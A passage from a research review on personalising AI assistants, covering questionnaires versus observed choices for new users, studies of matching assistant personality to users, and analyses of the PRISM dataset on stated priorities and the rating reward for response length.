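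Averaging n choices cuts the noise variance to L/n. The average then has a total variance of 1 + L/n, of which 1 is real, so its squared correlation with the true preference is 1/(1 + L/n), or n/(n + L). A questionnaire that correlates at r with the true preference has a squared correlation of r². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of choices that would be equally informative:

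n = L × r² / (1 − r²)

With L = 9, a questionnaire is as informative as about 0.9 choices if r is 0.3, and 3 choices if r is 0.5. If its errors are unrelated to the noise in the choices, this advantage stays the same as more choices accumulate. The next table shows how strongly predictions would correlate with people's true preferences.

| Choices observed | No questionnaire | Questionnaire with r = 0.3 | Questionnaire with r = 0.5 |
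|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The head start never shrinks when counted in choices, but 0.9 extra choices make little difference to someone who has already made 20.

This calculation is an illustration, and nobody has measured L for a typical assistant. It assumes that each person has one steady preference and that every choice bears on it equally. It also treats a choice as a graded measurement, while a real choice between two answers only shows which one the person preferred. Real choices therefore carry less information, so it would take more of them to match a questionnaire. A Facebook like probably carries more information than a choice between two answers because it singles out one film among thousands, which may be why a single like was enough to outperform the personality scores.

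L could also be far higher than 9. Chen and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.02 between the two halves of people's PRISM conversations, with about three conversations in each half. Taken at face value, this implies an L of about 147 per conversation. A questionnaire with r = 0.3 would then be as informative as about 15 conversations.

But L can be high either because people's ratings are very noisy or because people hardly differ in what they want. If the ratings are noisy, a questionnaire provides a lot of useful information for little effort. If people hardly differ, it still provides as much information as 15 conversations, but about differences too small to matter. The 0.02 is too imprecise to tell which explanation is right.

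### Language models as guessers and interviewers

A language model can use a new user's answers without any data on other users, because it can guess what such a person would want. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this on seven datasets of people's choices, such as between trains and cars. The model estimated quantities such as how much a given Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. The researchers converted these estimates into a starting prediction, which they updated as the person made choices.

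The guess was 5 to 40 percentage points better than starting from nothing on all seven datasets. But most of the improvement came from the model's general knowledge of the task. Adding facts about the person often made little difference to accuracy or reduced it. The study also fitted a statistical model to other people's choices in the same task, with and without the same facts. The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly before the person had made any.

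| Choice | Some of the facts used | Other people's choices: without facts, with facts | Language model: without facts, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | Driving licence, household cars | 71.1%, 78.3% | 46.8%, 61.9% |
| Beer | Usual beer type, typical price | 46.1%, 54.0% | 40.6%, 48.2% |
| Swiss intercity travel | Rail season ticket, travel class | 68.5%, 70.3% | 55.8%, 62.5% |
| Electric or petrol car | Electric car ownership, home charging | 65.8%, 66.0% | 55.9%, 53.5% |
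| New cars, US | Income, environmental attitudes | 64.0%, 64.1% | 56.5%, 52.3% |
| New cars, China | Income, environmental attitudes | 50.5%, 50.1% | 44.6%, 43.6% |
| Credit cards | Age, gender, income | 74.1%, 74.5% | 65.9%, 62.7% |

Each row is based on 100 test users, so differences of a few points may be chance. Facts helped most when they came close to describing the choice itself. For example, someone without a driving licence is unlikely to drive across London, and someone's usual beer is a good clue to their next one. But even closely related facts didn't always help. In the fourth row, knowing whether someone owned an electric car and could charge one at home added almost nothing.

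In the London, beer and electric-car datasets, starting from the language model's guess was no more accurate than starting from nothing once a single choice had been observed. In three other datasets, it remained 2 to 4 points more accurate until the end of the test. Overall, Arcanjo and colleagues found that the guess was as useful as a survey of about 6 to 40 other users, measured by a score that penalises confident mistakes, so a company with even a small survey could do without it.

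A model can also interview the new user. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five-question interviews before an assistant answered a medical, mathematical, social or common-sense problem. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Answers written for the average user's preferences, without any questions, scored between 72 and 82 across the four subjects. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made up its own questions, the answers scored between 18 and 31.

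That comparison puts the interviewer at a disadvantage, since the interviewer had no data on what other users want. But even after the researchers used trial and error to train the same model on other users' preferences, it beat the average-user approach in only one of four subjects. In mathematics, it ended up asking everyone the same questions.

The researchers' own method, CAPE, did better by splitting the task into two steps. It first uses existing users' profiles to estimate which preferences tend to go together, then selects the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the whole profile. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, the next question might be about formal definitions. CAPE scored between 77 and 87, 4 to 6 points above the average-user approach. Six random questions did as well as five chosen ones, so choosing the questions mattered less than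 knowing which preferences go together.

All the users in these tests were simulated, with steady preferences and consistent answers, which real people often lack. Bose and colleagues also removed any preference that appeared in at least a tenth of the tasks, to focus on needs specific to each problem. This excluded common preferences, such as Ruth's for concise answers, which a sign-up form could best capture, so the experiment can't show how much asking about them would help.

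### Films and assistants

A film site has a fixed catalogue, and many people rate the same film. The MovieLens dataset that De Pessemier's team used has about a million ratings of 3,706 films, an average of about 270 per film. An assistant writes a new response each time, and usually only one person reads it, so the assistant can't look up what people similar to Ruth thought of that response. It has to predict what she will like from features such as length, tone and format, so it misses any preference those features don't capture.

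An assistant's responses to the same question can vary in quality, whereas a film such as *Alien* is the same for everyone who rates it. If one of two answers to Ruth's question is wrong and she picks the correct one, her choice reveals little about her taste. Assistant choices are therefore noisier evidence of taste than film ratings, so by the formula a questionnaire is worth more of them.

An assistant's mistakes, on the other hand, are easier to fix. If an answer is too long, Ruth can ask for a shorter one and get it in seconds, whereas she can't change the length of *Alien*. Her request is also more specific than anything she ticked at sign-up.

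The biggest difference is that an assistant can face a cold start more than once with the same user. Someone who has rated 200 films is no longer a new user of a film site, but Ruth may still be a new user after 200 conversations about code if she asks for another kind of help. Bose and colleagues describe a person who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. If choices in one kind of task don't help predict choices in another, the questionnaire gives a new head start in each kind. With L = 9 and r = 0.3, it would be worth 0.9 choices in each of ten unrelated kinds of task, or about nine in total.

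That argument holds only if the questionnaire predicts preferences equally well in all ten. If what people want changes as much from task to task as Bose's example suggests, a single extroversion score is unlikely to do that.

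## Personality traits and the assistant manner people prefer

To use Ruth's extroversion score, an assistant's designers need a theory of what extroverts like. The usual one is the *similarity-attraction* hypothesis from social psychology, which Donn Byrne developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. According to this hypothesis, people are drawn to others who resemble them, so they would want an assistant about as outgoing or reserved as they are.

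In 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee used computer-generated voices to test whether people prefer a personality like their own. Extroverts preferred an extroverted voice, but the effect was weaker with text, according to *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025). The later studies it reviews have conflicting results. Katherine Isbister and Nass found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Spagnolli and colleagues matched a text-based health assistant to its users' personalities and found no benefit. Amin Kuhail and colleagues found that matching helped for extroversion but not clearly for agreeableness or conscientiousness.

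In another of these studies, by Völkel and Kaya, highly agreeable people especially liked a highly agreeable chatbot, as the hypothesis predicts. But most people disliked the disagreeable chatbot, whatever their own personality. A designer would therefore give everyone the agreeable one regardless of their questionnaire answers.

### Sharing a personality and sharing an opinion

Maximilian Eder, Clemens Lechner and Maurice Jakesch ran a much larger test of the hypothesis in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They measured extroversion in a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Each person also answered four questions about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, then discussed that topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers had randomly instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted,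 and to argue for or against the motion. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I enjoyed using the chatbot" on a five-point scale.

The instructions changed the model's behaviour. When GPT-5 judged 50 simulated conversations, it identified the assistant's personality in 47 of them and its opinion in all 50. Participants also found the extroverted model warmer.

Sharing an opinion with the model raised satisfaction, with a standardised effect of 0.156, meaning that one standard deviation more agreement went with 0.156 standard deviations more satisfaction. Sharing a personality had an effect of -0.045, which is small and in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. The pattern was the same for trust, with effects of 0.218 for opinion and -0.069 for personality.

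The negative sign arose because introverts liked the introverted model less than extroverts did. Satisfaction with the extroverted model hardly depended on participants' personality. For the introverted model, the paper reports r = 0.24, but its regression table shows that this number is a slope. Each extra point of extroversion, on a scale from -2 to 2, went with 0.24 points more satisfaction.

The next table uses the regression coefficients to predict satisfaction for people one point above or below neutral.

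| Participant | Satisfaction with one version | Satisfaction with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert | Extroverted model: 3.53 | Introverted model: 3.12 |
| Extrovert | Extroverted model: 3.65 | Introverted model: 3.60 |
| Opponent of the motion | Model in favour: 3.21 | Model against: 3.69 |
| Supporter of the motion | Model in favour: 3.64 | Model against: 3.42 |

Both the introvert and the extrovert are more satisfied with the extroverted model. By these coefficients, the introverted model would be the better choice only for people who score above 1.25 on extroversion, close to the top of the scale. In a group with equal numbers of the table's introverts and extroverts, average satisfaction would be 3.59 if everyone got the extroverted model and 3.38 if each person got a model like themselves.

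That calculation relies on the extroverted model's overall lead of 0.23 points. The regression table marks this lead as highly significant, but the paper's text reports it as not significant (p = 0.064). If the true lead is smaller, the introverted model would suit more people, but those people would still be extroverts.

Opinions, in contrast, do change which model is better. If the table's supporters and opponents of the motion were equal in number, matching people to models by opinion would give an average of 3.67, compared with 3.55 for giving everyone the model that argues against the motion.

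Participants reported both their opinions and their extroversion on a questionnaire, so both are self-descriptions, but only the opinion questions were about the topic of the conversation. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that a self-report predicts behaviour best when it is as specific as that behaviour. The result is therefore evidence against asking people general questions, but not against using self-descriptions at all.

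However, many requests don't involve opinions, and rewarding an assistant for agreeing with Ruth has risks. Opinions also concern what the assistant says rather than how it says it. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted a chatty assistant, which would have been an equally specific question about manner.

Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a discussion going with a partner who did little to help. If so, the result may not apply to tasks that need less conversation. They also suggest that people have become used to outgoing assistants and now treat that manner as the default.

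### Four people per group

*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects of personality, from a much smaller experiment. It recruited 32 university students, eight for each of the four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter: Rationals (analytical), Idealists (imaginative and driven by values), Guardians (responsible and careful about details) and Artisans (adaptable and keen on action). Half the students of each type used GPT-4 and half used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. They searched a table of student loans, wrote poems, improved an email and identified a lost city from clues, and rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5 after each task.

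Overall, the two models had almost the same average rating, 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude. But Rationals gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7, while Idealists gave GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. The paper reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 1.31 for Rationals and 1.44 for Idealists. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. If the gaps are real, a company could use a personality test to choose which model to offer someone.

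Each gap, however, compares four people with four other people. For groups of size n₁ and n₂, the usual approximation for the uncertainty is:

standard error of d = √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁ × n₂) + d²/(2 × (n₁ + n₂)))

With four people in each group and a d of 1.31, the standard error is √(0.5 + 0.107), or about 0.78, which gives a 95% interval from roughly -0.2 to 2.8. Rationals might therefore prefer Claude slightly or GPT-4 by a very large margin. The interval for Idealists runs from about -0.1 to 3.0.

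Each student's four ratings should not be counted as if they came from four people, because a harsh rater is likely to be harsh on all four tasks. Counting them that way would make the Rationals' interval too narrow, at about 0.5 to 2.1. Nobody used both models, so a harsh rater can also make a group seem to prefer the other model. If one of the four Rationals who used Claude marked everything two points lower than the others would have, the group's average would fall by half a point, which is most of the 0.6-point gap.

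The two gaps point in opposite directions, which is harder to explain by chance than either gap alone. If ratings vary equally in all the groups, the difference between the gaps has a p-value of about 0.02. But Rationals and Idealists differed the most of the six possible pairs among the four types, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.11. The result is a reason to run a larger study, preferably one in which everyone tries both models.

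Yunusov and colleagues chose the Keirsey sorter over the Big Five because it puts people into distinct groups. They argue that forming balanced groups from five continuous traits would take many more participants. But a study of continuous traits doesn't need groups, since it can relate people's scores directly to their ratings. Sorting people also discards information. For example, splitting a normally distributed score at its median weakens its correlations by about a fifth, and a study needs over 50% more people to compensate. Two people who gave nearly identical answers can also be classed as different types if only one of them falls on the Rational side of a boundary.

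A larger study with the same two models would still not show what the Rationals liked, because GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 differed in accuracy and knowledge as well as manner. People also used the models differently. On the loan task, some students wrote concise prompts, averaging 122 words, while others wrote prompts averaging 322 words, typically because they had pasted in much of the table. Students who wrote concise prompts were more likely to get correct answers.

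### When the best assistant is also the closest match

Experiments that change the manner of a single model avoid that problem, but they can have another. Rahman and Desai had 150 people in the US plan a day in New York with GPT-4o. The researchers set all five of the assistant's personality traits to low, medium or high. They then scored how closely each person's profile matched the assistant's, from 0 (the greatest possible distance) to 1 (a perfect match).

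Closer matches went with better ratings on all six measures, including trust and likeability, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. These correlations are weaker evidence for similarity-attraction than they appear, because the medium assistant was both the best liked and the closest to most people. The match score mostly depends on which assistant a person was given. Someone with the sample's average scores would have a match of about 0.80 with the medium assistant, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one.

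To separate the two explanations, Rahman and Desai compared people who had used the same assistant. In that comparison, the match explained only an additional 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in the ratings for which they report figures. The largest gain was in trust, and even there the evidence was borderline. They also sorted participants into three clusters by how well they matched their assistant, and the "Well-Aligned" cluster gave the highest ratings. But 77% of that cluster had used the medium assistant, and 98% of the worst-matched cluster had used the low one. A company could get most of the benefit by giving everyone the medium assistant.

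A stronger design has the same people try different assistants. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) did this with 26 people, mostly young men with a background in computing. Each person used extroverted, conscientious and neutral versions of GPT-4.1, one for each of three tasks. People who were more extroverted than conscientious tended to trust the extroverted version more than the conscientious one, and were more willing to rely on it (p = 0.019). Overall ratings leaned the same way, but less clearly (p = 0.098).

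Abukar and colleagues' result supports similarity-attraction, while Eder's experiment contradicts it. The two may be compatible because the alternative to an extroverted assistant was reserved in Eder's experiment but orderly and careful in Abukar and colleagues' study. An introvert could dislike the reserved assistant and still want an orderly one.

The versions also differed in length. The extroverted one averaged 146 words per reply and the conscientious one 90, so extroverts may simply have liked longer replies. If so, asking people how long they want replies to be would be more direct than giving them a personality test.

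The preferred version also depended on the task. The table shows the average ratings for trust and willingness to rely on the assistant.

| Task | Extroverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a claim about a detox diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

Each average comes from only about nine people, and the evidence that the best version varies by task is modest (p = 0.037). Participants' comments suggest a possible reason for the variation. They welcomed follow-up questions when planning a holiday, found them tiresome when they wanted a quick phone recommendation, and wanted evidence on the diet question. If this result holds up, knowing Ruth's task, which is usually clear from her first message, could matter more than knowing how outgoing she is.

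### Liking the help and doing better work

All the results so far concern what people think of an assistant. A personality match could also affect how well people work with it, and they don't necessarily work better with an assistant they like more.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, measured both personality traits and preferences. They gave 321 Japanese high-school students biology questions with feedback from GPT-5 in six designs. The plain design said whether the answer was right and explained the relevant reasoning. The others added highlighted keywords, concrete steps for revising, extra knowledge, fuller coverage or praise.

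After the plain feedback, 64% of students who got a question wrong corrected it on their next attempt, the highest share for any design. Students rated feedback with concrete steps similarly to the plain feedback, but were less likely to correct their answers after it. They may have found the steps helpful without getting closer to the right answer. Praise reduced both corrections and trust.

Furuhashi and colleagues also divided the students into three personality groups, labelled Social, Reserved and Adaptable. The groups' overall ratings differed on all six criteria, including trustworthiness and ease of understanding. But this doesn't show that they preferred different feedback, because one group may simply have rated everything lower. All three groups generally liked the highlighted keywords and rated praise relatively low. There were some smaller differences, such as in how much new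 knowledge each group felt it got from the design with extra knowledge. The researchers warn against treating these as evidence that people with different personality profiles systematically prefer particular designs.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, ran a larger experiment on the work people produce with an AI. They had 1,258 people make advertisements for a think tank, each with an AI partner that could chat, edit the text and choose images. The researchers randomly set each of the partner's Big Five traits to high or low, so they could test 25 pairings of a human trait with an AI trait. Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements.

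Several pairings affected the quality of the work. The largest effect was for extroverts, who made worse advertisements with a conscientious partner. A conscientious partner's effect on quality was 0.39 standard deviations lower for people with the highest possible extroversion score than for people with the lowest. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the difference would be about 0.1. Small gains in quality can still be valuable to an advertiser. Ju and Aral estimate that an effect of 0.39 would change the share of viewers who click on an advertisement by about 2.7%.

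None of the 25 pairings had a reliable effect on how participants rated the teamwork once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork on average, but that alone doesn't show which partner would suit them. Pairing could still affect teamwork, since the largest estimates were about 0.2 standard deviations and the study was too small to detect effects of that size reliably.

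The effects on quality don't follow a simple rule either. Extroverts wrote better text with an extroverted partner, and conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious one, as similarity-attraction might suggest. But conscientious people also produced better images with a partner high in openness, and agreeable people wrote worse text with an extroverted partner. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference explains which pairings help. A company that wanted to apply their results to another task or model would probably have to rerun the experiment.

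The chat records suggest one possible explanation. In the three worst pairings, the partner questioned people slightly less and followed their directions slightly more than it did with the trait set to low. People might not mind such a partner, even if their work suffers. However, the partner's messages differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between the high and low personality settings. Larger changes in manner might affect both the work and the ratings more.

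### Preferences made from traits

Some research on personality and assistants doesn't measure anyone's reactions to an assistant. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,200 preferences, each with a multiple-choice question about what the user would want. In one example, a friend likes new experiences but finds parties draining. A system that matches topics might suggest a rooftop mixer for Saturday because the friend once mentioned one, while a system that takes the friend's personality into account would suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

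The researchers tested whether a model could infer the answer to each question from preferences about other subjects. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, chose correctly 26% of the time when given no preferences, about the same as guessing among four options. It was right 29% of the time when given five preferences that reflected a mixture of traits, and 63% of the time when all five reflected the same trait as the question. In that last condition, the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time.

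The researchers generated the preferences from the traits, then used another model to remove any that didn't logically reflect the assigned trait. This filter would have excluded an introvert who loves rooftop parties, for example. A high score therefore means that a model can recognise the link between traits and preferences that the researchers built in. It doesn't show whether real introverts have those preferences, or that personality predicts 99% of what people want.

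The study's closest test of real tastes was a check with 15 people, who answered questions written for their own strongest traits. They preferred the supposedly correct option 91% of the time, but the researchers don't report how often people with the opposite trait chose it. If outgoing people choose a quiet Saturday with a few friends as often as reserved people do, the option is just popular, and knowing someone's personality doesn't help predict their choice.

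The dataset reveals a problem for assistants that try to infer personality from conversation. When the researchers asked Gemma to name the trait behind a preference, it identified high traits every time but low ones, such as introversion, at most 40% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made models avoid descriptions that sound unflattering. An assistant with this bias could mistake a reserved user for an outgoing one, even if she had described her tastes accurately.

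## Stated priorities compared with ratings of real responses

The PRISM dataset lets researchers compare what people say they want from an AI with how they then rate real responses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data in late 2023 and describe the process in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants began with a survey, moving sliders to show how much attributes such as factuality and creativity mattered to them.

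She would then have held about six conversations: two about anything she liked, two about something connected with her values and two about a controversial topic. Each time, up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered her first message. She rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that she couldn't see. She continued with the model she had rated highest. Afterwards, she rated how well that model's first answer did on seven attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute mattered to her choice.

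The same seven attributes therefore appear as priorities, perceptions and reasons. Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's perceptions and reasons over their conversations and correlated them with the priorities. Perceptions and reasons were strongly correlated with each other for every attribute except safety, but both correlated only weakly with priorities. People who had called creativity important were not much more likely to say later that they chose responses for being creative.

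Poor self-knowledge is one possible explanation, but Kirk and colleagues suggest others. A person who cares about safety may have found none of the responses safe, or may never have raised a topic where safety mattered. Some people may also have wanted something different from an experiment than from their own assistant, such as finding out what a provocative model would say. Another possible reason is that people hardly disagreed about how important the most popular attributes were. Average importance was between 86 and 90 out of 100 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, and a correlation is hard to detect when answers vary so little. The average for reflecting the user's own values was 54, and answers varied much more.

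This comparison also sets one self-report against another. It can't show whether people who prioritise creativity give higher ratings to creative responses.

### What a rating rewards

Chen and colleagues took up that question in October 2026, using the 1,396 participants who went on to hold conversations. They compared only responses to the same message, so that generous raters and hard questions wouldn't distort the results. In simplified form, their analysis is:

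rating = conversation baseline + sum over features of [(β + γ × priority) × feature] + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation baseline accounts for whatever the responses to one message have in common. A feature is a property of a response, such as length, measured in standard deviations from the average for responses to the same message. The model effect accounts for how popular a model such as GPT-4 is in general, and the position effect accounts for where the response appeared on the screen.

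β is the number of points that a typical person adds for one standard deviation more of the feature. γ is how much that number rises when a person's priority for the matching attribute is one standard deviation higher. If γ is zero, knowing someone's priorities doesn't help predict what they reward.

Chen and colleagues measured each priority relative to the person's other ratings. They subtracted the person's average importance rating from each rating, then divided by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. If Ruth's seven ratings average 78 with a standard deviation of 17, and she gave factuality 95, her priority for factuality is +1. This stops people who rate everything highly from seeming to care about everything more than others do. It also excludes 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating.

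### Three ways to measure an attribute

To estimate γ for factuality, researchers need to know how factual each response was. Chen and colleagues measured each attribute in three ways. The simplest was a computer calculation based on the text. The right-hand column below shows how closely each calculation matched participants' perceptions of the attribute, on a standardised scale where 0 means no association.

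| Attribute | What the computer measured | Association with perceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 0.01 |
| Safety | Phrases such as "be careful" | -0.01 |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Reflecting the user's values | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.02 |
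| Covering several viewpoints | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.08 |
| Fluency | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and similar faults | 0.09 |

Most of these measures are crude. For example, a false date counts towards factuality as much as a true one. The associations may look weaker than they are, because participants described only the response they liked best and mostly rated it highly.

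The second method combined these seven features with five others: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user and refusal language. Chen and colleagues weighted each feature by how strongly it predicted people's perceptions of the attribute. They fitted the weights on half the participants and applied them to the other half.

The third method gave each response the average score that *other* participants had given the model that wrote it, regardless of what the response said. Ruth never saw these scores. If other participants found GPT-4 factual, every GPT-4 response got a high factuality score, even if the one Ruth received was full of errors.

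| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, all three measures in one analysis | Average γ, each measure on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Features combined to match perceptions | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.93 |

People's stated priorities are linked to what they reward when attributes are measured by other people's perceptions, but no link appears with text features alone. The link is specific to the attribute. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the models' scores on a different attribute, the average γ was -0.06. The size of the link is uncertain, with an interval of 0.15 to 1.13 when they repeated the whole procedure on resampled participants. They planned the text-feature test in advance but added the three-way comparison later.

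It is too early to conclude that people think in terms of impressions rather than features of the text, because scores averaged over many raters contain less noise than a measurement of one response, and that difference alone could produce a larger γ. The combined features predicted perceptions poorly in the half of participants not used to fit them, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12.

A text feature like the one for factuality also doesn't capture differences in what people mean by the word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that among PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. A count of numbers and names might reflect what the first group wanted but not what the third did.

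Other people's perceptions have a similar weakness when the attribute is personal. In the joint analysis, γ ranges across attributes from 1.50 for helpfulness to 0.17 for reflecting the user's values, although the estimates for single attributes are imprecise. Other participants who said that a model reflected "my values" meant their own values, which may not be Ruth's.

### How much 0.85 points matters

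Suppose Ruth's priority for factuality is +1 and Amir's is -1. They each rate a response from each of two models that differ only in perceived factuality, by one standard deviation. If γ is 0.85, Ruth's ratings would favour the more factual model by 1.7 points more than Amir's would. In a typical PRISM conversation, the gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings was 52 points.

Even 1.7 points is more than real models would usually produce, because the models that people found factual were nearly always the ones they found helpful and fluent. The models' scores on different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92. With seven scores that closely correlated, a model's score on one attribute typically differs from its average across all seven by only √((1 − 0.92) × 6/7), or about 0.26 standard deviations. An advantage of that size in factuality alone would separate Ruth and Amir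 by about 0.4 points.

A person's relative priorities can help choose between models only if the models have different strengths, and these 21 mostly differed in overall quality. The seven priorities add up to zero, so if a model is better at everything and γ is similar for all the attributes, the extra points for attributes Ruth ranks highly cancel the points lost on those she ranks low. When Chen and colleagues removed overall quality from the scores, the average γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero.

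### The reward for length

None of the sliders covered response length, but of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the user's message and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Kirk and colleagues report that several participants raised length themselves, using the survey's box for other wishes to ask for short or concise responses.

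Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and those responses may really have contained more facts and viewpoints, so the association doesn't show that people like padding. Separating a preference for length from a preference for content would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the content the same.

Participants tended to name an attribute as a reason for choosing a response if they thought the response did well on it, with a standardised association of 0.55. The reasons they gave were almost unrelated to how much longer the response was than the others, with an association of 0.03.

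PRISM probably overstates how much users of current assistants would like longer responses. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Response lengths still varied, with a median of 57 words, and in a response that short, another 20 words can be enough to make an additional point. About 13% of the responses broke off mid-sentence because they reached a hard length limit.

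Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on a French government website where people compare anonymous models without such a cap. The median answer was 691 tokens (words or pieces of words). An extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

Length still matters in recent data. In *Worth the Wait?*, answers about 2.7 times as long as the alternative were chosen 13.9 percentage points more often. Length also predicted the choices of PRISM participants who returned in 2025 for *PRISM-X*.

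### Asking for shorter or longer answers

After each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences about what had been good or bad and what they would change. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests about length in these comments. The rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed answers from 24%.

For each conversation, the researchers then looked at the same person's comments on their *other* conversations. They subtracted the share that asked for longer answers from the share that asked for shorter ones. Moving this net share from 0 to 1 lowered the reward for length by 6.16 points.

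Suppose Ruth asked for shorter answers after one of her five other conversations. Her net share is 0.2, so her predicted reward for a standard deviation of extra length falls by about 1.2 points, from 5.56 to roughly 4.3. She should still rate longer answers higher than shorter ones. Her predicted reward for length would reach zero only if she had asked for shorter answers after about nine conversations out of ten. If Amir asked for longer answers once, his predicted reward would rise from 5.56 to roughly 6.8.

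The link held, with a smaller coefficient of -3.50, when the researchers used only comments on earlier conversations. They detected no link when they used comments on the same conversation, even though those comments were about the responses the person had just rated. Someone who rates a long first answer highly may be tired of long answers by the end of the conversation, when she writes the comment.

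An independent coder checked the rules for finding requests. About a quarter of what the rules flagged was not a request, and they missed roughly four in five of the requests people had made. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

When Chen and colleagues analysed the requests and priorities together, the coefficient for requests hardly changed, and relative priorities added no detectable information about the reward for length. But this comparison favours requests, because they were about length and none of the sliders was. Participants also wrote their requests after seeing what models produce, but set the sliders beforehand.

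A fairer test would ask people about length before their first conversation, once in general terms and once as a specific request. The evidence for requests about features other than length is weaker. People who mentioned formatting in their comments seemed to give more weight to lists and headings, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

In the unadjusted slider ratings, one vague priority was linked to how much people rewarded length as strongly as specific requests about length were. People who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less, and each standard deviation of either measure made a difference of 0.78 points. Nobody had predicted the link with values, so it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose the length of an answer.

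### Real differences that six conversations can't reveal

Even the most popular models in PRISM didn't suit everyone. Kirk and colleagues estimated that in the US sample, the model people chose most often would win only 45% of the time against three others. But a person may choose a different model because her question has changed or she rates inconsistently, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stable tastes.

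Chen and colleagues separated differences between people from differences between conversations with the same person. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average reward for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these individual rewards follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal, and the rest prefer longer ones to varying degrees. The reward varied as much between the same person's conversations as it did between people.

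This seems to conflict with the correlation of only 0.02 that Chen and colleagues found between the two halves of people's conversations. But each half has about three conversations and eleven ratings, and the ratings also depend on many other things, such as whether the answers were correct or were cut off.

In a simulation, the researchers generated artificial ratings with stable differences between people as large as those they had estimated. The two halves still correlated at only 0.044 for length, so real differences made up 4.4% of the variance in the estimates. In rating points, the real differences had a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the noise must have had a standard deviation of about 20. Three conversations would therefore reveal almost nothing about Ruth's taste for length.

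Researchers can still detect that people's tastes differ, even when they can't tell what any one person's tastes are. If tastes are stable, ratings from two conversations with the same person should be slightly more alike than ratings from conversations with different people. This similarity is far too small to detect in one person's ratings, but it can be detected across 1,396 people. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* explains the advantage of a hierarchical model, which estimates noise separately instead of leaving it hidden in each person's average.

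Chen and colleagues tested for stable differences between people in their taste for length. Their test statistic was 103, and it never exceeded 8 in 200 simulated datasets without such differences. But a method that makes fewer assumptions gave a wide range for the size of these differences, which included zero. The evidence for stable tastes therefore depends on the hierarchical model being roughly right.

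If these differences are real, an assistant could eventually learn them. With noise at the simulated level, real differences would make up half the variance in the estimates after about 65 conversations. Many people have that many conversations with an assistant, but they rarely rate several answers in each one.

### Predicting which response people prefer

Chen and colleagues tested whether any information about a person helps predict which of two responses that person will rate higher. They used data from 1,309 people with at least four conversations each and made predictions for conversations they had held back. The pooled baseline was 65.8% accurate and used the features of each response, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added to this baseline or replaced it.

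| Change to the baseline | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities, matched to text features | -0.23 | -0.45 to 0.00 |
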